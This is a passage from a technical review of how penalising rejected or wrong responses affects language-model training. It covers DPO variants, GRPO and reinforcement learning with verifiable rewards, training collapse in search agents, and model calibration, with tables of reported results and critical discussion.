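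Gate-DPO consistently weakens the downward push relative to the upward one, but the downward push isn't always weaker than under DPO. As the gate approaches zero, the loss becomes a form of supervised training on the preferred response. Over the first 4,500 examples of Pythia-410M's training, the average weight fell by 43.5% with DPO and by about 25% with either gate. A rise in the preferred response's likelihood under Gate-DPO could therefore come from less squeezing, less gradient overlap or more training on the preferred response.

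### Seven methods on one small model

Mouiche and Bahi compared these methods on Pythia-410M, using the same data and measurements as in their DPO run described earlier. The table shows average changes in log-probability.

| Method | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
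| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence level | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token level | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

IPO and sequence-level Gate-DPO reached the same margin, but with Gate-DPO the preferred response ended 2.12 higher and unrelated responses fell much less. The size of the margin therefore doesn't determine how far other text falls. IPO's margin gain is puzzling because, with β at 0.1, the loss should pull it towards 5.

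DPO is harder to compare with Gate-DPO because DPO's margin grew much more. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the probability of the preferred response rose briefly before it fell, so an earlier DPO checkpoint with a margin gain of 8.48 might give that response a much higher probability than the final checkpoint does. Comparing Gate-DPO with that earlier checkpoint would show how much it improves on stopping DPO early.

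The weak result for DPO-Shift is also hard to interpret. Mouiche and Bahi see it as evidence that a single factor for all pairs isn't enough, but they don't state what factor DPO-Shift used. Its margin grew slightly more than DPO's, contrary to the usual trade-off, which suggests that the factor was close to 1, whereas the gates averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.7 during training.

Zhang and colleagues had already used a very similar gate, based on the average log-probability per token, for their 72-billion-parameter vision-language model. When they replaced it with a fixed factor, the CIDEr score fell only from 142.6 to 141.5. Accuracy on MMMU and MMBench, two broader tests of image understanding, fell by 1.0 and 1.3 points. Much of a gate's benefit may therefore come from weakening the downward push in general, and less from choosing where to weaken it.

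Gates might also help for a reason unrelated to squeezing. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, studied recommendation models trained against many rejected items at once. Adding more rejected items helped up to a point, then reduced accuracy even though the loss kept falling. The model already separated most of the added items easily from the preferred one. The share it ranked wrongly rose from 6.3% to 7.6% during training. Hu and colleagues argue that easy cases crowd out the difficult ones in the average gradient. A gate that reduces the weight of very unlikely responses would also leave more of the gradient for difficult cases.

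With Gate-DPO, the preferred response became more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, with the same thresholds throughout. The method added less than 5% to training time. Its main drawback is having to choose the thresholds, since the probabilities that count as very unlikely vary with the model and dataset.

### Changing how the optimizer steps

Luo and colleagues keep the DPO loss but change the optimizer, using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method originally designed to help networks generalise. They attribute squeezing to a residual that grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves most, and SAM makes training sensitive to this curvature. It first moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them using that gradient.

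For a small step, this changes the earlier formula for each component of the residual to

$$e_k' \approx \left(1 - \eta\,\mu\left(\lambda_k + \tilde{\rho}\,\lambda_k^2\right)\right) e_k$$

Here ρ̃ is ρ rescaled by the lengths of the feature vector and the residual. For a downward step, where η is negative, a negative ρ̃ slows the residual's growth, most strongly in the directions where it would grow fastest. If ημ and ρ̃ are both −0.5, growth per step falls from 20% to 16% in a direction with curvature 0.4, but only from 5% to 4.75% in a direction with curvature 0.1.

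An upward step needs a positive ρ̃, which makes the residual shrink faster. In practice, one positive ρ works for both upward and downward steps, because the DPO loss already gives the rejected term a minus sign. Luo and colleagues apply the method only to the output layer, which adds 2–3% to training time. Applying it to the whole network would nearly double the time per step.

With GPT-2 on one dataset and Pythia-2.8B on another, the method raised the probability of preferred responses, slowed the drop in probability of rejected ones, and kept the model's most confident responses from gaining probability. It also improved DPO's results on most tests of quality. In comparisons with human-preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, Pythia-2.8B's win rate rose from 56.4% to 60.5%. Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 19.0% to 23.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, but its length-adjusted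 win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 13.1% to 13.9%. Setting ρ to 100 times its best value made Pythia-2.8B worse than ordinary DPO.

Luo and colleagues also tried a version of Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. On test prompts, the refusal rate was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with SAM. If the test set had 65 prompts, as those percentages suggest, the model refused one fewer prompt after DPO than before training, and two more after DPO with SAM. DPO did so little harm here that the experiment provides little evidence on whether SAM can prevent the collapse that Razin and colleagues saw. Adding SAM to CHES filtering gave a clearer gain, raising the refusal rate from 78.5% to 87.7%.

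The likelihood curves fit the curvature explanation, but the quality gains are weaker evidence for it. SAM improves many kinds of supervised training that involve no rejected responses, so it could help DPO for the same general reasons. Mistral-7B's evaluation loss fell while its training loss stayed close to ordinary DPO's, which is consistent with better generalisation.

### Whether likelihood predicts quality

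A smaller margin could mean that a model has learned less about the preferences. Mouiche and Bahi reply that DPO's larger margin comes partly from suppressing the rejected response far more than necessary. IPO and Gate-DPO produce equal margins with very different side effects, which supports part of this reply. But it doesn't show that a model whose margin grows by 8.48 learns as much as one whose margin grows by 14.45.

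Yang and colleagues' experiments are a better test because they vary one factor over a wide range and measure answer quality. The table gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Lower factors made the preferred responses more likely.

| Factor on the rejected term | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| 0.6 | 6.169 | 6.331 |
| 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
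| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |

The models that assigned the highest likelihood to the preferred responses gave the worst answers, though they still did better than the SFT models, which scored 5.64 and 5.88. Llama scored slightly higher with a moderate factor than with DPO. No fixed factor beat DPO for Qwen, although raising the factor from 0.95 to 1 during training gave a score of 7.044. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 on 80 questions are small, but both models' scores dropped at low factors.

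Likelihood can also rise a lot with almost no change in quality. Yang and colleagues report that perplexity on preferred test responses was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 with a factor of 0.95. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical token probability, so that probability rose from about 0.05 to 0.22. Yet the MT-Bench scores with that factor were no higher than DPO's for either model.

Likelihood can still be a useful warning sign. In the 16 tool-calling runs described earlier, a drop in the preferred response's likelihood was a better sign of a bad checkpoint than a small margin was. A steep fall can indicate that the model is losing good behaviour, while a further rise beyond some point may only mean that it imitates the dataset more closely. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments on real preference data, SFT alone achieved less reward than DPO, even though SFT makes the preferred response very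 likely.

Some tests of these remedies favour likelihood by design, because they reward closeness to a reference answer. In Yang and colleagues' win-rate test, the judge saw the dataset's answer and assessed each response on both its closeness to that answer and its general quality. DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO on this test when its factor was close to 1. Mouiche and Bahi's judges chose whichever response was closer in meaning to a reference answer. Gate-DPO and the gated versions of other methods won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time, but each comparison used only 30 prompts. Both DPO and Gate-DPO often produced repetitive text at this scale. When asked to describe the sea from a beach, the DPO model repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times, while Gate-DPO gave instructions for building a 3D model of the sea. GPT-5.4 judged the DPO answer closer to the reference.

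MaPPO's results are less open to this objection, because AlpacaEval 2 compares answers with those of another model instead of the preferred responses in the training data. The results show that weakening the push against rejected responses that are nearly as good as the preferred ones can improve answers in models of up to 32 billion parameters. But Lan and colleagues illustrate the change in likelihood with individual examples, so it isn't clear whether the models with the largest gains in likelihood also improved most.

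## Penalising wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments described so far used a fixed set of response pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers as it trains, and on many mathematics and coding tasks a program can check whether each answer is right. Researchers call this setup reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, so wrong answers produce a negative gradient, as rejected responses do in DPO.

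Experiments with penalties for wrong answers seem to contradict each other. In some, a model improved when training only penalised its wrong answers. In others, the penalties held down the probability of right answers or made training collapse.

### Comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics models, samples several answers to each problem and scores each one against the rest. If answer *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

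$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. A positive advantage pushes the tokens' probabilities up, and a negative one pushes them down.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are right, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, so a wrong answer is penalised more on a problem that the model usually solves. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on training. Subtracting the mean produces the negative gradient, since no reward here is below zero.

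GRPO also limits these pushes through clipping, which DPO does not use. GRPO multiplies each push by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the answer was sampled. For a token in a wrong answer, the push usually stops once this ratio falls below 0.8. The model then writes new answers, and the ratio starts again from 1.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight answers per problem. To separate the effects of reward and penalty, they only rewarded right answers in one run and only penalised wrong answers in another.

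They measured the results with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. Pass@1 reflects how reliable a single answer is. At large *k*, the measure also depends on how varied the answers are, because 256 near-copies of one wrong answer are no better than one. To reduce noise, researchers draw *n* answers, count the *c* right ones, and calculate the chance that *k* of them picked at random would include a right one:

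$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two of eight answers are right, for example, Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The table shows average results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a competition with much harder problems.

| Training | MATH Pass@1 | MATH Pass@256 | AIME Pass@1 | AIME Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
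| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training on wrong answers alone came within a point of GRPO and PPO at Pass@1 and kept Pass@256 at the base model's level. After training on right answers alone, the model failed in all 256 attempts on some problems it could previously solve. The AIME gains at Pass@256 are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7 and 53.3 is two problems.

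Entropy followed the same pattern. It stayed close to the base model's level when training used only wrong answers, and dropped quickly when training used only right answers. With GRPO and PPO, it was in between.

Qwen3-4B can either reason at length before answering or answer directly, and Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in the direct mode. Penalising wrong answers alone raised it to a Pass@1 of 94.0 and a Pass@64 of 98.0 on MATH, about the same as GRPO (93.9 and 98.2). Training only on right answers didn't improve it. However, the untrained model already scored 94.5 at Pass@1 in its reasoning mode, so the penalties mainly gave the direct mode access to an ability the model already had.

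Zhu and colleagues propose Weighted-REINFORCE, which trains on both right and wrong answers but multiplies the reward for right ones by 0.1. It had the best or joint best score on MATH at every *k* up to 64.

### Why right and wrong answers have different effects

Zhu and colleagues explain their results with the gradient for a single token. If *y* is a token in a wrong answer, the logits change as

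$$\Delta z_y \propto -\,p_y(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i \propto p_y\,p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

This is the downward step described earlier, multiplied by the token's own probability. The paper lists three advantages. If the model is almost certain of a token, such as a routine piece of grammar, then 1 − *p*ᵧ is close to zero and the token's logit barely moves, even when the token appears in a wrong answer. The other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model shifts towards alternatives that were already likely. The penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

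The formula doesn't explain why the two kinds of training differ so much. Let *P* be the total probability of all right answers to a problem. Training on right answers minimises −*P*, and training on wrong answers minimises 1 − *P*. The two losses differ only by a constant, so their exact gradients are identical. The difference must come from how training works in practice, mainly because each update uses only a few sampled answers.

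The choice between penalising wrong answers and rewarding right ones can matter even on a problem that the model always solves. There are no wrong answers to penalise, so training only on wrong answers leaves the model unchanged. Training on right answers keeps raising the probability of whichever solutions the model happened to sample. Those solutions then become more likely to appear in the next batch, and over many updates a solution with a slight lead can come to dominate by chance.

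Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, also trace the loss of diversity to right answers. They prove that a right answer is more likely to gain probability if it was already likely under the starting model, because training can reward only the answers it samples. They also prove that if training had access to every right answer, the probability of each would grow by the same factor. This would not change the balance between right answers, so the narrowing must come from sampling. Their remedy gives a larger reward to right answers that were unlikely under the starting model, and it raised both Pass@1 and Pass@k on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

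### Results on other models

How well training on wrong answers alone works depends on the model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as the standard method.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers alone matched DAPO at Pass@32. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs got worse when trained on only right or only wrong answers, but improved when trained on both. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on wrong answers, its reward fluctuated without steady progress and its output eventually turned into garbled characters. When trained on right answers, the same model at first learned to guess the answer without working through the problem.

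Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declines noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, while Weighted-REINFORCE avoids this decline. Problems that the model never solves may contribute to it. GRPO ignores these problems because it normalises rewards within each group of answers, which makes every advantage zero when all the answers are wrong. Zhu and colleagues turned off this normalisation, so their method kept lowering the probability of the model's answers to these problems with no right answer to reinforce.

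### Right answers that barely gain

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for likelihood displacement in GRPO. They sampled eight answers to each problem and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. For each of these, they applied a single GRPO update, measured the average change in the right answers' log-probability, and reset the model before the next problem.

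Some right answers hardly gained probability, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model many lost it. Deng and colleagues call a fall, or a rise too small to matter, "lazy likelihood displacement". When they removed the penalties by setting all negative advantages to zero, the right answers usually gained far more, so the penalties had been limiting their gains. The exceptions were some right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which gained more with the penalties.

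The smallest gains occurred on problems where the wrong answers were nearly right. In one example, the question is how many primes below 30 are odd. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly but leaves out 29 in the last step and arrives at eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token in that answer equally, including those in the correct steps.

Deng and colleagues extend Razin and colleagues' theorem on longer responses from pairs to groups. The penalty on position *k*′ of a wrong answer does more harm to the right answers as this score grows:

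$$s_{k'} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'} \left\langle h^+_{i,k},\, h^-_{k'} \right\rangle$$

Here *h* and α are the feature vectors and coefficients from that theorem, and the sums run over all positions *k* in all right answers *i*. This score, unlike the CHES score, applies to a single token and keeps the coefficients. In the example, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" scored high.

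The remedy reduces the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. In the single-update test, it increased the right answers' gain on every problem, and by much more than randomly removing the same number of penalties did. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after full training.

| Model | Base | GRPO | GRPO with reduced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
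| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

These gains are less certain than the likelihood results. For the 3B model, they come almost entirely from the two smallest tests, where a single problem changes the score by 2.5 or 3.3 points, while accuracy on the larger MATH500 fell from 66.6 to 65.6. Each model also answered each problem only once.

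Removing all the penalties lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 41.1 with GRPO to 39.8. As in the preference experiments, a larger rise in the correct answers' likelihood didn't guarantee better performance.

### Collapse in search agents

This displacement slows learning in single-turn mathematics. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, found that it can do much more damage when a model uses a search engine. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write a search query, read the retrieved passages, and then either search again or answer. The reward depended only on the final answer.

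All four models collapsed within 300 steps of ordinary GRPO. In the run described in detail, the likelihood of the right answers at first stayed flat while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood declined slowly, although the reward was still improving. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and the reward fell to zero. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the likelihood of the right answers on more than half of the questions tested.

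Deng and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong answers that are unlikely under the model and resemble right ones. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a right answer's search. Because the retrieved passages are unlike the model's own text, they also make whatever it writes next less likely. In what the researchers call a "death spiral", less likely tokens have larger prediction errors and so produce larger updates, which lower the likelihood further.

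The fall must come from search queries that differ in wording but have similar internal features, or from later parts of the answers. A query shared by right and wrong answers isn't enough to cause it, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. A query that appears word for word in every answer gets no net push, and one that appears in all the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones gets a net push upwards.

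The remedy adds a penalty whenever an update lowers the total log-probability of a query or answer that did at least as well as its group's average. The penalty counts only the tokens that became less likely. If the log-probabilities of three tokens in a query change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, the total falls, so the penalty is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. With this penalty, training stayed stable for all four models. With a much smaller penalty weight, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct still collapsed, at about step 220 instead of step 200. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering datasets.

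| Model | GRPO | GRPO with the likelihood penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The GRPO column comes from an earlier paper and uses the best checkpoint before each collapse, so much of the improvement may come from being able to train for longer. For the 3B base model, a version that encourages more searching by putting less weight on the final answer's tokens reached 0.440.

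*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a similar collapse, in which search agents' output turned into letters mixed with random symbols and then into repeated words. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones throughout almost all of training. This fits the account above, but a correlation within a run can't show that the imbalance caused the collapse.

### The same formula with the opposite conclusion

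Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, start from nearly the same gradient as Zhu and colleagues, in which each alternative's logit rises in proportion to *p*ᵧ*p*ᵢ. They conclude that penalties reduce diversity, because tokens that were already likely gain the most and unlikely tokens gain almost nothing. They call this a "rich-get-richer" effect.

In their account, collapse happens in two steps. Rewarding one right answer lowers the probability of the others, including valid ones. When the model later makes a mistake, the penalty moves probability to answers that are still likely and doesn't restore the alternatives that became unlikely. The model eventually stops sampling those alternatives, so it can't be rewarded for them.

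To estimate how many valid reasoning steps a model would lose if confined to its first choice of token, researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the written solutions to 1,000 MATH problems and checked its prediction at each position. The solution's next token was the model's first choice 83.8% of the time and among its top eight choices 97.5% of the time. They infer a loss of about 16%. That is probably too high, because a token that differs from the written solution may begin an equally valid step.

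The method changes only the updates on wrong answers. As well as lowering the probability of the wrong token, it raises the combined probability of the eight tokens that the reference model ranks highest, excluding the penalised one. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with *K* at 256 for three and 16 for the other two.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B Pass@1 | Pass@K | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct Pass@1 | Pass@K |
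|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 77.0 | 18.8 | 55.1 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 76.6 | 25.1 | 43.8 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 44.5 | 75.1 | 22.0 | 47.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues' approach | 48.6 | 77.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Anchored Policy Optimization | 50.7 | 78.1 | 25.5 | 47.1 |

The method had the best averages among the trained models, but the results don't show that penalties cause the loss of diversity. GRPO rewards right answers as well as penalising wrong ones, so either could have caused the large drop for Llama. The baseline that emphasises wrong answers had a higher Pass@K than GRPO, as Zhu and colleagues would predict. Removing the extra push lowered Pass@1 on the Qwen model from 50.7 to 48.9, still about the same as GRPO's. This is evidence that the extra push helps, but it doesn't show that ordinary penalties are destructive.

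The extra push is also limited because, by Wang and colleagues' derivation, it raises each of the eight tokens in proportion to that token's current probability. A valid alternative whose probability has fallen almost to zero therefore still gains very little.

### Why both readings can be right

The two groups emphasise different parts of the same result. In the earlier five-token example, a step against A, the most likely token, raised the probability of all the others and increased entropy, as Zhu and colleagues describe. But B gained more than E, and the ratio of B to E rose from 20 to about 24, so the alternatives became less equal among themselves, as Wang and colleagues point out. A penalty can therefore make a distribution flatter overall while barely raising the probability of its rarest tokens.

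A step against E sharpened the distribution instead, so the effect of a penalty depends on how likely the penalised response is. On-policy sampling mostly selects likely responses. In the example, the model would draw A 70% of the time and E only 1%. But a fixed preference dataset can contain an unlikely response like E for every prompt.

Under Zhang, Fu and colleagues' estimate of entropy changes, penalising A with a small step of size *s* raises entropy by about 0.15*s*, while penalising any other token lowers it by between 0.26*s* and 0.36*s*. If training penalised each token as often as the model draws it, these changes would cancel exactly, whatever the distribution. Penalising fresh samples therefore doesn't inherently sharpen predictions, at least for small steps. The effect depends on which tokens appear in the wrong answers.

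Tang and colleagues tested this in full training runs by changing the size of the penalty on either the most likely or the least likely 20% of tokens in wrong answers. Stronger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy, and stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it, as the softmax analysis predicts.

Rare tokens still matter in long answers. A token with a probability of 0.01 is sampled about ten times in a thousand similar positions. Each time, the push on it is nearly at full strength, because GRPO divides by the token's probability at sampling, which cancels the factor *p*ᵧ in Zhu and colleagues' formula. The factor describes how often such pushes happen rather than their strength.

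Pushing likely tokens down too far can also make a model fail. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled output of Qwen3-8B-Base to probability moving steadily away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones become common. Entropy also rose sharply in the search agents before they collapsed. Entropy falls in the squeezing effect, so checking only for falling entropy would miss this second kind of failure.

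*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) provides more evidence that penalties on likely text can be harmful. Its method keeps training stable by leaving out samples to which the model already assigns very high probability. Training still collapsed when the method left out only the likely samples with positive advantages and kept those with negative advantages.

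### Old samples and rare successes

On-policy sampling gives less protection as samples age. An answer that was likely when the model wrote it may become unlikely after many updates, and training then penalises text that the model would no longer write. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) measured how much sample reuse GRPO tolerates by making 1,024 updates before sampling again, where about four is usual.

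With the normal clipping limits, training was stable but levelled off at a lower accuracy because the limits blocked more and more of the updates. Loosening the limits gave strong early gains, followed by a collapse. Just before the collapse, the tokens in wrong answers had become much less likely than when the model wrote them.

The researchers then tested which updates caused the collapse. They looked for tokens in wrong answers whose probability had fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. Removing the updates on those tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the updates on the other tokens after them did.

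This result refines the explanation based on unlikely targets. GRPO's probability ratio already shrinks the push on a token that has become very unlikely. But later tokens can still have ordinary probabilities given the text before them, so they keep receiving large pushes even though the model would almost never generate that text by itself. This happens because GRPO applies the ratio to each token separately and doesn't account for how unlikely the whole answer has become.

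Tian and colleagues therefore drop the whole of a wrong answer once any of its tokens crosses the threshold. This rule let them make 4,096 updates from four rounds of sampling. Accuracy matched or exceeded that of standard GRPO on four of five models, and training was about 1.5 times as fast on average. Reusing answers can thus be safe if training stops penalising those that the model is already unlikely to produce.

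Fresh samples can also cause problems when almost none of the model's outputs are valid. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) studies a 3-billion-parameter model that writes programs with formal proofs of correctness. If one output in 256 is valid and each group has eight, about 97% of groups contain no valid output and have no effect on training. In the few groups with a success, the entire penalty falls on seven particular failures, which are a poor sample of all the ways to fail. Yang presents this as a plausible but unproven cause of collapse. His remedy is to run supervised training on verified examples first, which raised the share of valid outputs from 0.4% to 26.6%.

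Yang also notes that the developers of Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter model for mathematical proofs, saw its output format break down early in training. They responded by randomly discarding some of the samples with negative advantages.

### How much weight to give wrong answers

Dropping the penalties rarely works well. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) removed parts of the GRPO loss one at a time and found that training only on positive advantages was unstable and gave consistently worse results. Removing the clipping did no harm in those experiments, which suggests that clipping matters less with fresh samples than it did in Tian and colleagues' runs, which used old ones.

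The best balance between right and wrong answers is less clear. Zhu and colleagues gave right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. Tang and colleagues tried several ratios on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues had also used, and got the best validation results when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. They found that the ratio mattered much more than the absolute size of the weights. Larger weights on right answers made the training reward rise faster but reduced entropy and shortened the model's answers.

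Giving wrong answers too much weight can make the result of training depend on chance. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes two runs with identical settings in which penalties dominated. One remained fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about step 78. A weighting that works in one run may therefore fail in the next, and many comparisons in this area don't report repeated runs.

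Some newer methods change the balance during training. Tang and colleagues' method first gives extra weight to likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in right ones, both of which help keep entropy high. It then gradually reduces the extra weight, because keeping it too long led to collapse. *EAPO* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to open-ended questions, sets the weight of positive samples by comparing the model's current entropy with its entropy at the start.

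## Likelihood, diversity and calibration

Squeezing concentrates probability on the outputs that were already most likely. Whether this makes the model overconfident depends on how often those outputs are right. A model that raises the probability of its answers from 0.6 to 0.9 becomes overconfident if 60% of them are right, but better calibrated if 90% are.

### Measuring calibration

Many calibration studies use multiple-choice questions. They measure a model's confidence in option *j* as that option's share of the probability given to all the options:

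$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{\pi_\theta(j \mid x)}{\sum_{j'} \pi_\theta(j' \mid x)}$$

This answer confidence can stay the same while every option becomes less likely. Suppose options A to D have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Training then makes the model start most replies with a full sentence, and all four probabilities fall to a tenth of their original values. The log-probability of A falls by 2.3, but its answer confidence is still 0.6 because its share of the four options' total probability hasn't changed.

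Open-ended questions need another method because one answer can have many wordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 responses to each question and use a second model to group them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 say "Paris" in some form, the answer confidence is 0.70. By this measure, confidence would hardly have changed when "Yes" lost probability to other spellings of "yes" in Razin and colleagues' one-word experiment.

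Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gap between answer confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_b) - \mathrm{conf}(B_b)\right|$$

In this invented example, training makes a model more confident without changing any of its answers.

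| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easier ones | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 50 harder ones | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The ECE is 0.025 before training (half of 0.05) and 0.28 afterwards.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model only to reduce its calibration error. Its ECE fell to 0.0002, but its accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) adds an "overconfidence gap", the average confidence minus the accuracy. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

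*Cal-DPO* (2024) uses "calibration" differently, to refer to the scale of the reward implied by the model's log-probabilities. A model can be calibrated in this sense and still be overconfident about facts.

### Models before and after tuning

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Xiao and colleagues studied four open models, three of them trained with DPO, on questions from three multiple-choice datasets. They then tried several ways to repair the calibration, two of which are in the table. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, which spreads probability more evenly across the answers without changing the top one. The other method is supervised training on the correct answers to 3,000 questions.

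| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B (DPO) | 62.3% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Olmo 2 7B (DPO) | 62.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B (DPO) | 63.3% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.4% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

The supervised repair barely changed the models' scores on tests of general answer quality, so they didn't need to be overconfident to keep the benefits of preference tuning. Temperature scaling could have undone DPO's effect if DPO had only multiplied every logit by the same factor, but it removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error in the DPO models.

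These figures can't show how common the problem is, because Xiao and colleagues chose the four models partly for their poor calibration. They found that the official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated. Vicuna's overconfidence may also have a cause other than training against rejected responses. The paper labels Vicuna as a model trained with human feedback, but describes its training as fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations shared by users, which would not involve rejected responses.

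Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by following a single model through its training stages. They tested the original Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the DPO stage caused the miscalibration, but that stage introduced new data and a new loss along with the downward push on rejected responses.

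Across more than 650 tests on models from four families, pretrained models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Models with further training were often poorly calibrated, and they were typically overconfident. But pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about school mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, yet many individual samples disagreed with it. Concentrating probability on the top answer would improve calibration in this case.

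### Overconfidence without squeezing

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of pretrained models to the loss they are trained on. Suppose a model chooses between two possible answers with a confidence of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training on the log-probability of correct text therefore tends to remove such errors, provided the model can learn to predict how its own answers will be distributed.

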